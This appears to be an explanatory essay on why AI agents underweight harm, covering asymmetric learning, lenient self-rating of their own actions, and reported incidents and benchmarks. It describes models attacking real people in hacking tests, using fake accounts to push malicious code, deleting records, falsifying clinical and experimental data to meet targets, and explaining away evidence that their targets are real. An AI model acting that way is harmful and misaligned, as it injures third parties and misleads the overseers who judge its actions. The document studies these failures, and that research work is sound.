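A simple learning algorithm can also underestimate a danger after a run of good luck. Suppose the delivery agent's shortcut crosses a weak bridge instead of flower beds. The bridge gives way on 1 trip in 25, doing damage of 100, so the average damage is still 4. The agent starts with the correct values, 6 for the shortcut and 7 for the long way, and a learning rate of one half. The first safe crossing gives a reward of 10, which raises the shortcut's value to 8. The agent now prefers the shortcut, and two more safe crossings raise the value to 9.5. Its *w* is still 1, because a collapse would lower its reward by the full 100, but its lucky crossings have made its forecast wrong.

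This agent has no counterpart to NASA's change of standard, because its reward still counts all the damage no matter how often it has crossed. The closest matches are designs in which experience changes the measure of harm, such as those where the default follows the agent's habits or where the agent learns preferences by counting what it observes. These designs can reduce *w* directly.

The filter on familiar damage resembles prioritised replay, except that an agent learns about a harm before it stops rehearsing it. At NASA, the filter kept the people with the final say on a launch from ever learning how serious the damage was.

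It is harder to find a counterpart in learning agents for the reversed burden of proof. Some training methods penalise a model for departing from its earlier behaviour, so the model switches to a safer action only if the improvement outweighs the penalty. This also favours carrying on as before, but the designer sets the penalty in advance, whereas Thiokol and NASA reversed their usual rule in one evening without fully noticing that they had done so.

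The analogy also fails because people can reason about causes and disagree with each other. Boisjoly knew that cold rubber seals badly before any shuttle had exploded. The agent at the bridge learns only from its rewards, so it can't discover the danger until the bridge collapses. But a designer can let the agent cross a simulated bridge thousands of times, while NASA had only 24 flights to learn from.

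An organisation can also pass its acceptance of harm on to an algorithm. Suppose the delivery company hears no complaints for a year, decides that flattened flowers are tolerable, and stops penalising the agent for them. After retraining, the agent's *w* for the flowers is 0 because the company changed its standard.

People who let AI agents run commands without asking permission could make the same mistake as NASA. If an agent does serious damage in 1 session out of 200, a user has a 61% chance of seeing none in 100 sessions, and may conclude that the agent is safe. The near-miss experiments suggest a partial remedy. When a safeguard blocks a dangerous command, the program could list the files the user would have lost, so the user sees that a disaster almost happened.

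## How people and language models judge their own actions

NASA's managers grew more confident with every safe landing and learned too little from the damaged O-rings. A single agent can make a similar mistake if it learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. People seem to do this mainly when they made the choice themselves, and an early language model did the same. Newer models often react more strongly to bad news, but many models still rate their own work higher than they would rate the same work in a fresh conversation.

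### Learning more from good surprises

The delivery agent's learning rule treats all prediction errors alike. An asymmetric rule has one learning rate, α₊, for outcomes that are better than expected and another, α₋, for outcomes that are worse:

new value = old value + α₊ × (reward − old value), if the reward is above the old value

new value = old value + α₋ × (reward − old value), if the reward is below it

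Suppose outcomes of +4 and −4 are equally frequent, so the true average is 0, and the rates are 0.3 and 0.1. Starting from a value of 0, a good outcome adds 1.2 and a bad one takes away only 0.4, so the value drifts upwards. It stops drifting when the two changes cancel on average:

0.3 × (4 − V) = 0.1 × (V + 4)

This gives V = 2. More experience doesn't help, because the value keeps moving around 2 however many outcomes the agent sees.

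Now suppose the shortcut does damage of 8 on half the trips and none on the others. The average damage is still 4, and each trip yields either 10 or 2, for an average of 6. With the same learning rates, the agent comes to value the shortcut at 8, as if the average damage were only 2, and prefers it to the long way.

If the shortcut does damage of 4 on every trip, its value settles at 6 whatever the learning rates, because the prediction errors shrink to zero. Unequal rates only make the agent learn more slowly. Starting from a value of 10, it needs 14 trips before it prefers the long way, compared with 4 if both rates were 0.3.

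An asymmetric learner therefore discounts harm it fails to predict but not harm it fully expects, which is nearly the reverse of the original worry. The discount is largest when harm is rare and serious. If the shortcut did damage of 40 on one trip in ten, the agent would estimate the average damage per trip at about 1.4 instead of 4. The error is in the forecast and not in *w*, as it was at the weak bridge.

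### Free and imposed choices

*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) reviews evidence that people and other animals learn asymmetrically in many kinds of task. Four experiments in *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (Chambon, Théro and colleagues, 2020) suggest that the asymmetry depends on who made the choice.

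Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren't Told What Choices to Make* describes an experiment in which participants pressed a key to pick one of two symbols. They learned by trial and error which symbol earned more points, and later exchanged their points for money. When they chose freely, they learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones. In other trials, the computer told them which symbol to pick. They still pressed the key, but good and bad outcomes affected their learning equally.

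In trials that also revealed what the other symbol would have earned, participants learned more when that symbol would have lost them points. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had found the same reversal in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*. People evidently learn most from outcomes that show they chose well, whether they gained points or avoided losing them.

Chambon and colleagues also compared choices to move with choices to hold still. The bias was the same in both, so it seems to come from deciding rather than from moving. Sensory attenuation depends heavily on what the body is doing, so it and the bias probably have different causes.

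Participants learned more slowly from imposed choices than from free ones, and *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* reports the same difference. A driver whose employer insists on the shortcut might therefore take longer to learn how much damage it does, but end up with a more accurate estimate than a driver who chose it. This is a guess, since the experiments involved money rather than harm, and people may learn differently when someone else bears the loss.

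In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz found in simulations that agents with a confirmatory bias could earn more than unbiased ones. One likely reason is that the bias exaggerates the difference between options. Suppose a gambler always plays a machine that wins 75% of the time and also sees the results of a machine that wins 25% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.3 for results that confirm the choice and 0.1 for results that don't, the gambler's estimates settle at 90% and 10%. The gambler is then less likely to switch to the worse machine in a moment of confusion.

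By the same arithmetic, if the gambler always plays the worse machine, the estimates for both machines settle at 50%, so the gambler has no reason to switch, even after watching the better machine win three times as often. *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms*, a summary of the 2022 review by the École normale supérieure in Paris, suggests that adding such biases to AI algorithms could improve their performance. That might be true of average reward, but the biases could still be a bad idea for an agent whose first habit happens to be harmful.

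### Habit or bias

People who like to repeat their choices can look as if they learn asymmetrically. Suppose the delivery agent correctly values the shortcut at 6 but tends to repeat its last route. A researcher who sees only its choices might conclude that it had discounted the damage. This habit could also explain why the asymmetry appears only in free choices, if people tend to repeat their own choices but not the computer's.

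Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people, using a model that allowed for both habit and asymmetric learning. The estimated choice-confirmation bias shrank but remained significant in most experiments.

In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran argue that this control isn't strict enough. They simulated people who learned symmetrically but tended to repeat their choices, then fitted the combined model to the simulated data. The fits showed a learning bias in nearly every experiment, although the simulated people had no such bias. With their preferred fitting method, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials per person, whereas most experiments have 200 to 400.

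They therefore tested whether the bias in real data was larger than the false bias expected from habit alone. It was larger in five of ten experiments, including two of the four by Chambon and colleagues, and in four of ten on a measure that adjusts for how fast people learn overall. The bias was still clearly present when they pooled all ten experiments, so it is probably real but smaller and less consistent than earlier studies suggested.

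Their pooled estimate of the difference between the two learning rates is about 0.1, half the difference in the delivery example. With rates of 0.35 and 0.25, the agent would value the unpredictable shortcut at about 6.7 and still go the long way. Vidal-Perez and colleagues also found that simulated agents with a bias of this size tended to prefer a safe option to a risky one with the same average reward, probably because a run of bad outcomes makes an agent stop choosing the risky option before it can learn that the run was bad luck. So a bias of typical human size may not make people take risky shortcuts, although a larger one could.

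### A language model at the slot machines

Language models can also learn from outcomes described in their prompts. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) gave the human tasks to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. In the first task, the model chose between two slot machines in each of four imaginary casinos. Each machine paid 50 cents or nothing. Before every choice, the model received a list of its earlier results.

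Schubert and colleagues then found that the learning rates that best explained its choices were 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes worse than expected, a much stronger asymmetry than in people. On average, a learner with these rates would estimate that a machine wins about 90% of the time when it actually wins half the time.

In the second task, the model was also told what the machine it didn't choose would have paid, and the asymmetry reversed for that machine, as it does in people. In the third task, some of the listed results came from "someone else" playing. The model's learning rate for its own plays was 0.35 for good outcomes and 0.08 for bad ones, but a single rate for both best described how it learned from the other player's results.

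This looks much like the human difference between free and imposed choices, but the experiments differ. The human participants still pressed the key themselves on imposed trials. The model's prompt instead described another player's turns and specified that winnings from them wouldn't count towards the model's total. The asymmetry could have disappeared because the model hadn't chosen, because it hadn't acted, or because it had nothing at stake.

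Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch to earn as much reward as possible in these tasks. The networks showed all three patterns, which suggests that a learner can acquire the asymmetry because it increases reward, without copying it from human writing. The researchers caution that the asymmetry may not increase reward in other tasks, and that some other process could produce the same choices.

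Habit is an obvious possible explanation, because their analysis didn't allow for a tendency to repeat choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows that this tendency can be strong in language models. Versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose repeatedly between two options that were equally likely to give a reward. People split their choices about evenly, but the models almost always started with the option labelled X, and one or two early rewards were often enough to make them keep choosing it.

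### Newer models often overreact to bad news

Several newer models respond more to losses than to gains, the opposite of what would be expected from an optimistic learner. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five models on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and must learn which decks pay best in the long run. All five did better than people, and they generally reacted more strongly to outcomes than people did, especially to losses.

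In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) found a similar bias in some of the latest models when they write advice for their own future use. Many AI agents save lessons from past tasks and read them before later ones. Nakayashiki gave 11 models the record of a task in which an agent had used one of two tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one was clearly more reliable. The agent had either picked the more reliable tool and failed by chance, or picked the other and succeeded by chance. Each model wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model then read it along with the log and chose a tool for the next run.

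After a chance failure of the better tool, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they had read the lesson and in 0.4% when they had read an irrelevant note. Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. The effect of chance failures was substantial in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and small or absent in five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

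The instructions seem to explain much of this. After a failure, the models were asked for concrete recovery procedures, which encourages a model to recommend a change even when none is needed. When the models got the same instruction after successes and failures, and were allowed to say that nothing should change, they chose the worse tool after only 3.1% of chance failures. The effect was also much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent of each other. Without that statement, a failure is a reasonable ground for suspecting that the better tool has just broken.

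Two other experiments found strong reactions to new evidence. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models a patient's details and then changed those details. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the models' risk estimates by about 20 percentage points more than equally strong evidence of improvement. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which laboratory conditions to try next, and every model drew stronger conclusions from the results than a rational agent would.

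*DERELAB* (2026) found the opposite tendency when it tested whether models revise a conclusion after learning of an exception to the rule behind it. Confirmation bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though extended thinking suppressed it in one model, Qwen3-32B. A model may therefore revise its conclusions too little in a logic puzzle even if it revises them too much when given a number from a laboratory.

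Schubert and colleagues compared a model's own choices with choices someone else made, but none of these newer experiments does. Nakayashiki's models, for example, chose a tool after reading only that a tool "was used". So the evidence that a language model learns optimistically from its own choices and evenly from other people's still comes from one old model. If current models do overreact to failures, they should become more cautious after unexpected damage, perhaps too cautious.

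### Rating one's own work

People also look kindly on what they have already chosen. Khullar and colleagues cite research showing that people keep investing in failing projects because they started them, and later see their own decisions as better than the alternatives they rejected. They looked for something similar in ten language models. (Their term, self-attribution bias, has another meaning in psychology, where it refers to people crediting their successes to skill and blaming their failures on luck.)

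The researchers compared three ways of asking a model to rate an action. In the baseline, a user shows the model the action in a new conversation. In the same-turn condition, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn condition, the action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. The researchers also varied whether the model or somebody else had actually produced the action.

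In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches, which are small changes to a program, and rated how likely they were to be correct. Each program's own tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 saw the patches in a new conversation (the baseline), the probability that it rated a random working patch above a random broken one was 0.99. When it saw them as its own, the probability fell to 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous turn, mainly because it rated its broken patches too highly.

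Khullar and colleagues also tested safety by planting comments in the code that encouraged insecure changes, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when it was rating its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

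Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. The bias depends on the action appearing in the model's own part of the conversation, and it is usually much stronger if the model really produced the action. When ten models rated essays they hadn't written, seven were harsher on average if the essays were presented as their own. But models underrated some risks in computer-use scenarios they hadn't written, so the bias doesn't always require real authorship.

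Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning before it rated the harmfulness of code did not consistently increase or reduce its bias. It was the only model tested this way, and newer models with much longer reasoning might be less biased.

These ratings don't measure *w*, because they are judgements rather than choices. But if a developer used them in training, they could lower *w*, just as damage missed by a tired reviewer could. If the delivery agent reported its damage of 4 as 2 and the company subtracted only 2, training would give the agent a *w* of 0.5 and teach it to take the shortcut.

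### Why a model might go easy on itself

One possible explanation is that a model becomes committed to an answer once it has given it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to stick with their first answer even after receiving advice against it. The effect disappeared when the first answer had come from another model, so the models weren't just favoring whatever answer was already there. According to Nakayashiki's summary of the work, the same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so commitment doesn't make a model ignore criticism.

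Familiarity is another possible explanation for the bias. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and others, which found that models give higher scores to text they find more predictable. A model's own writing is very predictable to it. This explanation comes closest to the idea that agents discount what they expect. But a patch contains the same text whether a model reads it in a new conversation or as its own earlier reply, so a preference for familiar text should raise both ratings equally. Familiarity could still help a model recognise its own work, which would explain why the bias is usually strongest when the model really wrote the patch.

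Khullar and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training models to behave as coherent agents. A model that leaks a document and then calls the leak a serious risk contradicts its own conduct, and training may have taught it to avoid such contradictions. This explanation is hard to distinguish from commitment, since both predict that a model will stand by its earlier actions. Comparing a model before and after the training that gives it a consistent character would help, because the earlier version should have less of the bias if that training caused it.

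The results don't rule out that the bias is instead something like sensory attenuation, a weaker response to effects the model predicted. Good patches gained less from the bias than bad ones, as one would expect if the model discounted harm, because a good patch has little harm to discount. But a steady discount would lower a risk rating of 10 to perhaps 7, and some ratings fell from 10 to 0. That looks more like a different judgment of the action than a weaker response to its effects. In people, the weaker feeling of their own touch also depends on a prediction made before the touch, and Khullar and colleagues didn't measure or vary what the models predicted when they acted.

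A follow-up could vary expectation as well as authorship. Half the models would write a patch and half would receive one from somebody else. Within each half, some would learn about the patch's side effects before anyone applied it, and the others only afterwards. If models rated the damage as milder whenever they had known in advance, whoever wrote the patch, expectation would be the cause. Letting the models withdraw the patch for a stated penalty would then show whether a milder rating also means a lower *w*.

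## AI agents that recognise a harm and cause it anyway

A model that judges its own work leniently may underrate the harm it does, but models also take actions that they call harmful when asked about them. The gap between judgement and action is how often a model calls an action harmful when asked, minus how often it refrains from that action. If the delivery agent answered on every trip that crossing the flower beds was harmful, but avoided them on only one trip in ten, its gap would be 90 percentage points.

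The agent may put a low weight, *w*, on harm, so that it foresees the damage and crosses anyway. Its forecast may instead be distorted, so that while working it wrongly concludes that the flowers are plastic, although it can see that they are real when somebody asks. It might also make no forecast until the question prompts one. Or its safety training may have taught it to answer questions about harm well without changing what it does on a long job. This last explanation is about where the gap between its answers and its actions comes from, so it could be true together with any of the others.

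### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured how well models could attack computer networks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs.

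In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone who had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model continued after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and stopped only when it reached its text limit. The project never accepted the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

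The instructions were partly to blame, because they mistakenly ruled out the route the institute had meant the model to take. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed, so without the attack it would probably have failed the whole task. This affects what we can infer about *w* from the incident. Suppose roadworks close the long way, and the delivery agent has to take the shortcut or earn nothing. With damage of 4, the shortcut scores 6 even at full weight, so the agent takes it. With damage of 40, it scores 10 − 40*w*, and the agent takes it only if *w* is below 0.25. Attacking a stranger's project to pass a test is surely more like the second case, since passing the test is worth so little. But an agent with no harmless way to succeed is under more pressure to cause harm than one that has a harmless alternative.

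### Adding evidence that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. A long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the program running the task sometimes replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

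The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In one, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns while another program imitated the internet, so the model could not affect anybody. In the other, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

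So the instruction prevented most of the attacks, while facts about the victim prevented none. Most models in HarvestBench, the tractor study, likewise spared few animals until the briefing mentioned moral conduct. Both results suggest that models give more weight to a harm when somebody tells them to avoid it. Even so, Mythos 5 did not reliably obey instructions. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 runs with the mistaken instructions, it tried to attack the route they ruled out. (It may have guessed, correctly, that this restriction was an error.)

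The attack rate stayed flat as the model's forecast of harm rose. This is strong evidence for a low *w* only if the model uses the same forecast during the task as it gives under questioning, and its reasoning suggests otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning in attacking runs from all the models they tested and found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of these runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may have made no forecast. Reasoning that did mention harm often included a claim that the target or the environment was simulated.

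These percentages don't measure how well thinking about harm prevents it, because they leave out the runs without an attack. Suppose a model considers harm in 50 of 100 runs and attacks in 10 of those, but attacks in 40 of the other 50. Then 20% of its attacks involve any thought of harm, while its attack rate is 20% when it considers harm and 80% when it doesn't. Mythos 5 did worse than this hypothetical model, because with 16 edits it attacked in every sample, including any in which it considered harm.

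The researchers also looked at how models justified claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that an AI was maintaining the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so limited ability doesn't explain these arguments.

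All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. A model that has often worked in simulations might tend to assume the maintainer is simulated without any such motive. But a constant tendency wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, an increase the evidence didn't support.

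### How other models behaved

Five other models (Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in cases where they answered that an attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A question about harm may prompt a model to notice a problem it would otherwise have missed.

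Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
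| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it didn't expect the attack to work. A delivery agent that spares the flowers because the gate is locked may have a *w* of 0. More capable models will find ways past more obstacles, so a low attack rate that depends on obstacles could rise in a successor with the same *w*.

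### The same evidence without the task

Anthropic had already studied four other incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during hacking tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left it on. In its assessment, published in September 2026, Anthropic was most concerned about a run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 outside systems installed it. The model described its surroundings as a simulation throughout the run.

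Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the acting model had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely than the acting model to read an output as evidence of a real system. The model and the output were the same, so the difference had to come from the context.

The model had good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions described one. Suppose an output is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A fresh instance that starts out undecided should become 91% confident that the internet is real, while an acting model that trusts its instructions and starts at 5% should reach only 34%. Both responses are reasonable, but a second, independent output of the same kind should take the acting model to 84%, and a third to 98%. Mythos 5 received a lot of evidence over many hours, so its instructions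 could justify concluding that it was in a simulation only early on.

A mistaken belief about the simulation doesn't fully explain the attack either. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. In several places, it had seen signs that a system was real and reasoned that its next step would work either way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

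An agent with a low *w* would behave this way. Suppose the delivery agent thinks the flowers are real with probability *p* and plastic otherwise. The damage is 40 if they are real and 0 if they are plastic, so the shortcut scores 10 − 40*pw*. At full weight (*w* = 1), the agent goes the long way when *p* is above 7.5%. If *w* is 0.1, it takes the shortcut until *p* is above 75%.

The other incidents show different failures. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, as one would expect if a false forecast had caused the attack. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

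Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name. It downloaded user data and deleted records. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its main error was therefore about permission. It may have understood what the attack would do and considered the attack acceptable.

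### Adding a thought about harm

In its October assessment of the institute's incident, Anthropic tested what would happen if the model had thought about harm earlier. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic first edited the model's reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people.

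An agent with a *w* near zero would have attacked regardless of what it thought about harm. Anthropic's result is therefore the best evidence that Mythos 5 would often have held back if it had predicted the harm in time. Järviniemi and colleagues' 16 edits had no effect, possibly because they added facts from which the model could have predicted harm, whereas Anthropic added the prediction itself.

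The two experiments also differ in timing, which seems to matter. Järviniemi and colleagues made their edits when the model was about to submit its code. When Anthropic replayed the run from the middle or end of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when edits showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that this is a kind of "momentum", which resembles the way models stick to an answer once they have given it. Self-attribution bias could add to it, since by then the attack appears in the conversation as the model's own work. To separate timing from content, researchers could add facts at the early points and a thought about harm at the late ones.

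Commitment could also explain part of the early result. A model whose reasoning contains a worry about harm may act cautiously to stay consistent with that reasoning, however much or little weight it gives to the harm.

### Business targets and falsified records

Hacking tests are an unusual setting for studying a model's regard for harm, because the task is to attack something. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on more ordinary work. Each of its 40 scenarios has a job description with ethical, legal or safety rules, a task of several steps and a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible people, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' test results were data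 entry errors, and overwrote them with values that met the trial's criteria.

A panel of language models scored each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation. Li and colleagues then asked the agents to judge the same runs. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's violations that the model itself called unethical.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Later called unethical |
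|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 62.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 43.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 89.7% |
| Minimax-M2.7 | 35.9% | 67.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.8% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 95.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 0% | No violations |

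The models called 247 of their 298 violations (83%) unethical, so they could usually recognise what was wrong with the behaviour. But they did so after being shown the finished run and told to look for violations, so this doesn't show that they foresaw the harm. The agents in *SEAM* also often missed a harm just before the final click if the decisive fact was several screens back.

Every scenario came in two versions. One instructed the agent to make sure of the result, and the other only mentioned what a good result would bring. The agent broke the rules in both versions in 109 pairs, only under the direct instruction in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. The direct instruction made violations somewhat more common, but many agents broke the rules without it.

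The setting made a much bigger difference. In two scenarios, agents had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and write a report. They manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The work was nearly the same, so task length probably doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have perceived different consequences or responsibilities in the two roles, which could affect either the forecast or *w*.

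Newer models weren't reliably better. The violation rate fell in five of nine model families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between 5.1 and 5.5.

Pressure can also change what models call harmful. In the MemeEconomy study, models called 81 of 92 items harmful in isolation, but acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same items under pressure. The models must have judged the items differently, stopped considering harm, or not reported it, because giving harm less weight should not by itself have reduced how often they acknowledged it.

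### What it costs to avoid the harm

Refusing to cheat or attack usually meant missing the target or failing the challenge, so these studies can't show how much a model would give up to prevent harm. HarvestBench can, because steering round each animal uses a set amount of fuel. If Claude Sonnet 5 has a fixed limit in each encounter on the fuel it would give up for the animal, its choices when steering round took 1 or 8 units imply that this limit is below 1 unit in 17% of encounters, between 1 and 8 in about 22%, and above 8 in about 61%.

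Changing how much a model must give up to avoid killing an animal shouldn't affect its forecast of whether the animal will die. The model's response to that change is therefore better evidence of how much weight it gives the harm than anything in the hacking tests. The evidence is imperfect, because a model that reasons towards convenient conclusions might do so more often when the honest conclusion requires it to give up more. The range of amounts tested is also narrow. A model might give up a lot to avoid attacking a real person, or almost nothing, and nobody has varied the amount in that case.

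### Which results separate the explanations

Each explanation has trouble with at least one result if it has to account for the gap by itself.

| Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| Adding a thought about harm cut attacks from 83% to 13% | A weight on harm near zero |
| Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 acknowledge more harm but hardly changed its actions | A distorted forecast |
| Some agents considered harm to real people and attacked anyway | No forecast |
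| Agents also cause harms they recognise in short tasks and single choices | Safety training that doesn't carry over to long tasks |

A combination of explanations fits Mythos 5 best. It seems to have started the attack without thinking much about harm, then explained away the evidence once the attack was under way. Its *w* was probably above zero, since an early thought about harm usually stopped it, but low enough that it continued when real harm was a serious possibility. This reading is tentative because it relies on different kinds of edits made at different points in the run.

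The argument that training failed rests partly on Opus 4.7. It had no violations in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, which limited agents to 50 steps, but it attacked a real company in four runs of another test. Anthropic's incidents in that test lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Length may not be the reason for the difference, because the work was also on a different subject and the benchmark's job descriptions spelled out the rules. GPT-4o also often chose harm in ManagerBench, which involves no long task. If training does fail to carry over, what matters may be whether the model is answering a question or doing a job, however long the job is.

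Järviniemi and colleagues think this failure is plausible but can't test it without details of how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training but didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic also found that adding alignment training reduced it, which suggests training can improve a model's forecasts as well as its answers.

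### Simulations, suspicion and stated reasons

Apart from the original incidents, all these experiments took place in simulations. If a model attacks after correctly concluding that its target is simulated, that doesn't show it would hurt a real person. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays of the incident. In Anthropic's recreation of its worst incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

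Suspecting a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intended. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, and attacked less. Anthropic thinks better training may explain some of the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models have improved, become better at spotting the test, or both. Finding out how much each contributes would require a test that models don't recognise.

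Models' statements about their own reasoning are also weak evidence. In July, Anthropic attributed its first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because its models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, and regretted having drawn conclusions about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Answers to direct questions have a similar weakness, since Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The measured gap between judgement and action depends on such answers, so its size depends partly on who the model thinks will see them. A further weakness of the benchmark by Li and colleagues is that language models did the scoring and no human checked it.

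None of these studies varies how expected the harm was. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence that there was a real victim, which changes how much harm the model should predict but not how long it has been predicting it. If expecting a harm made the model give it less weight, Mythos 5 might have attacked more readily as the evidence accumulated, but it was already attacking so often that the rate could rise little or not at all.

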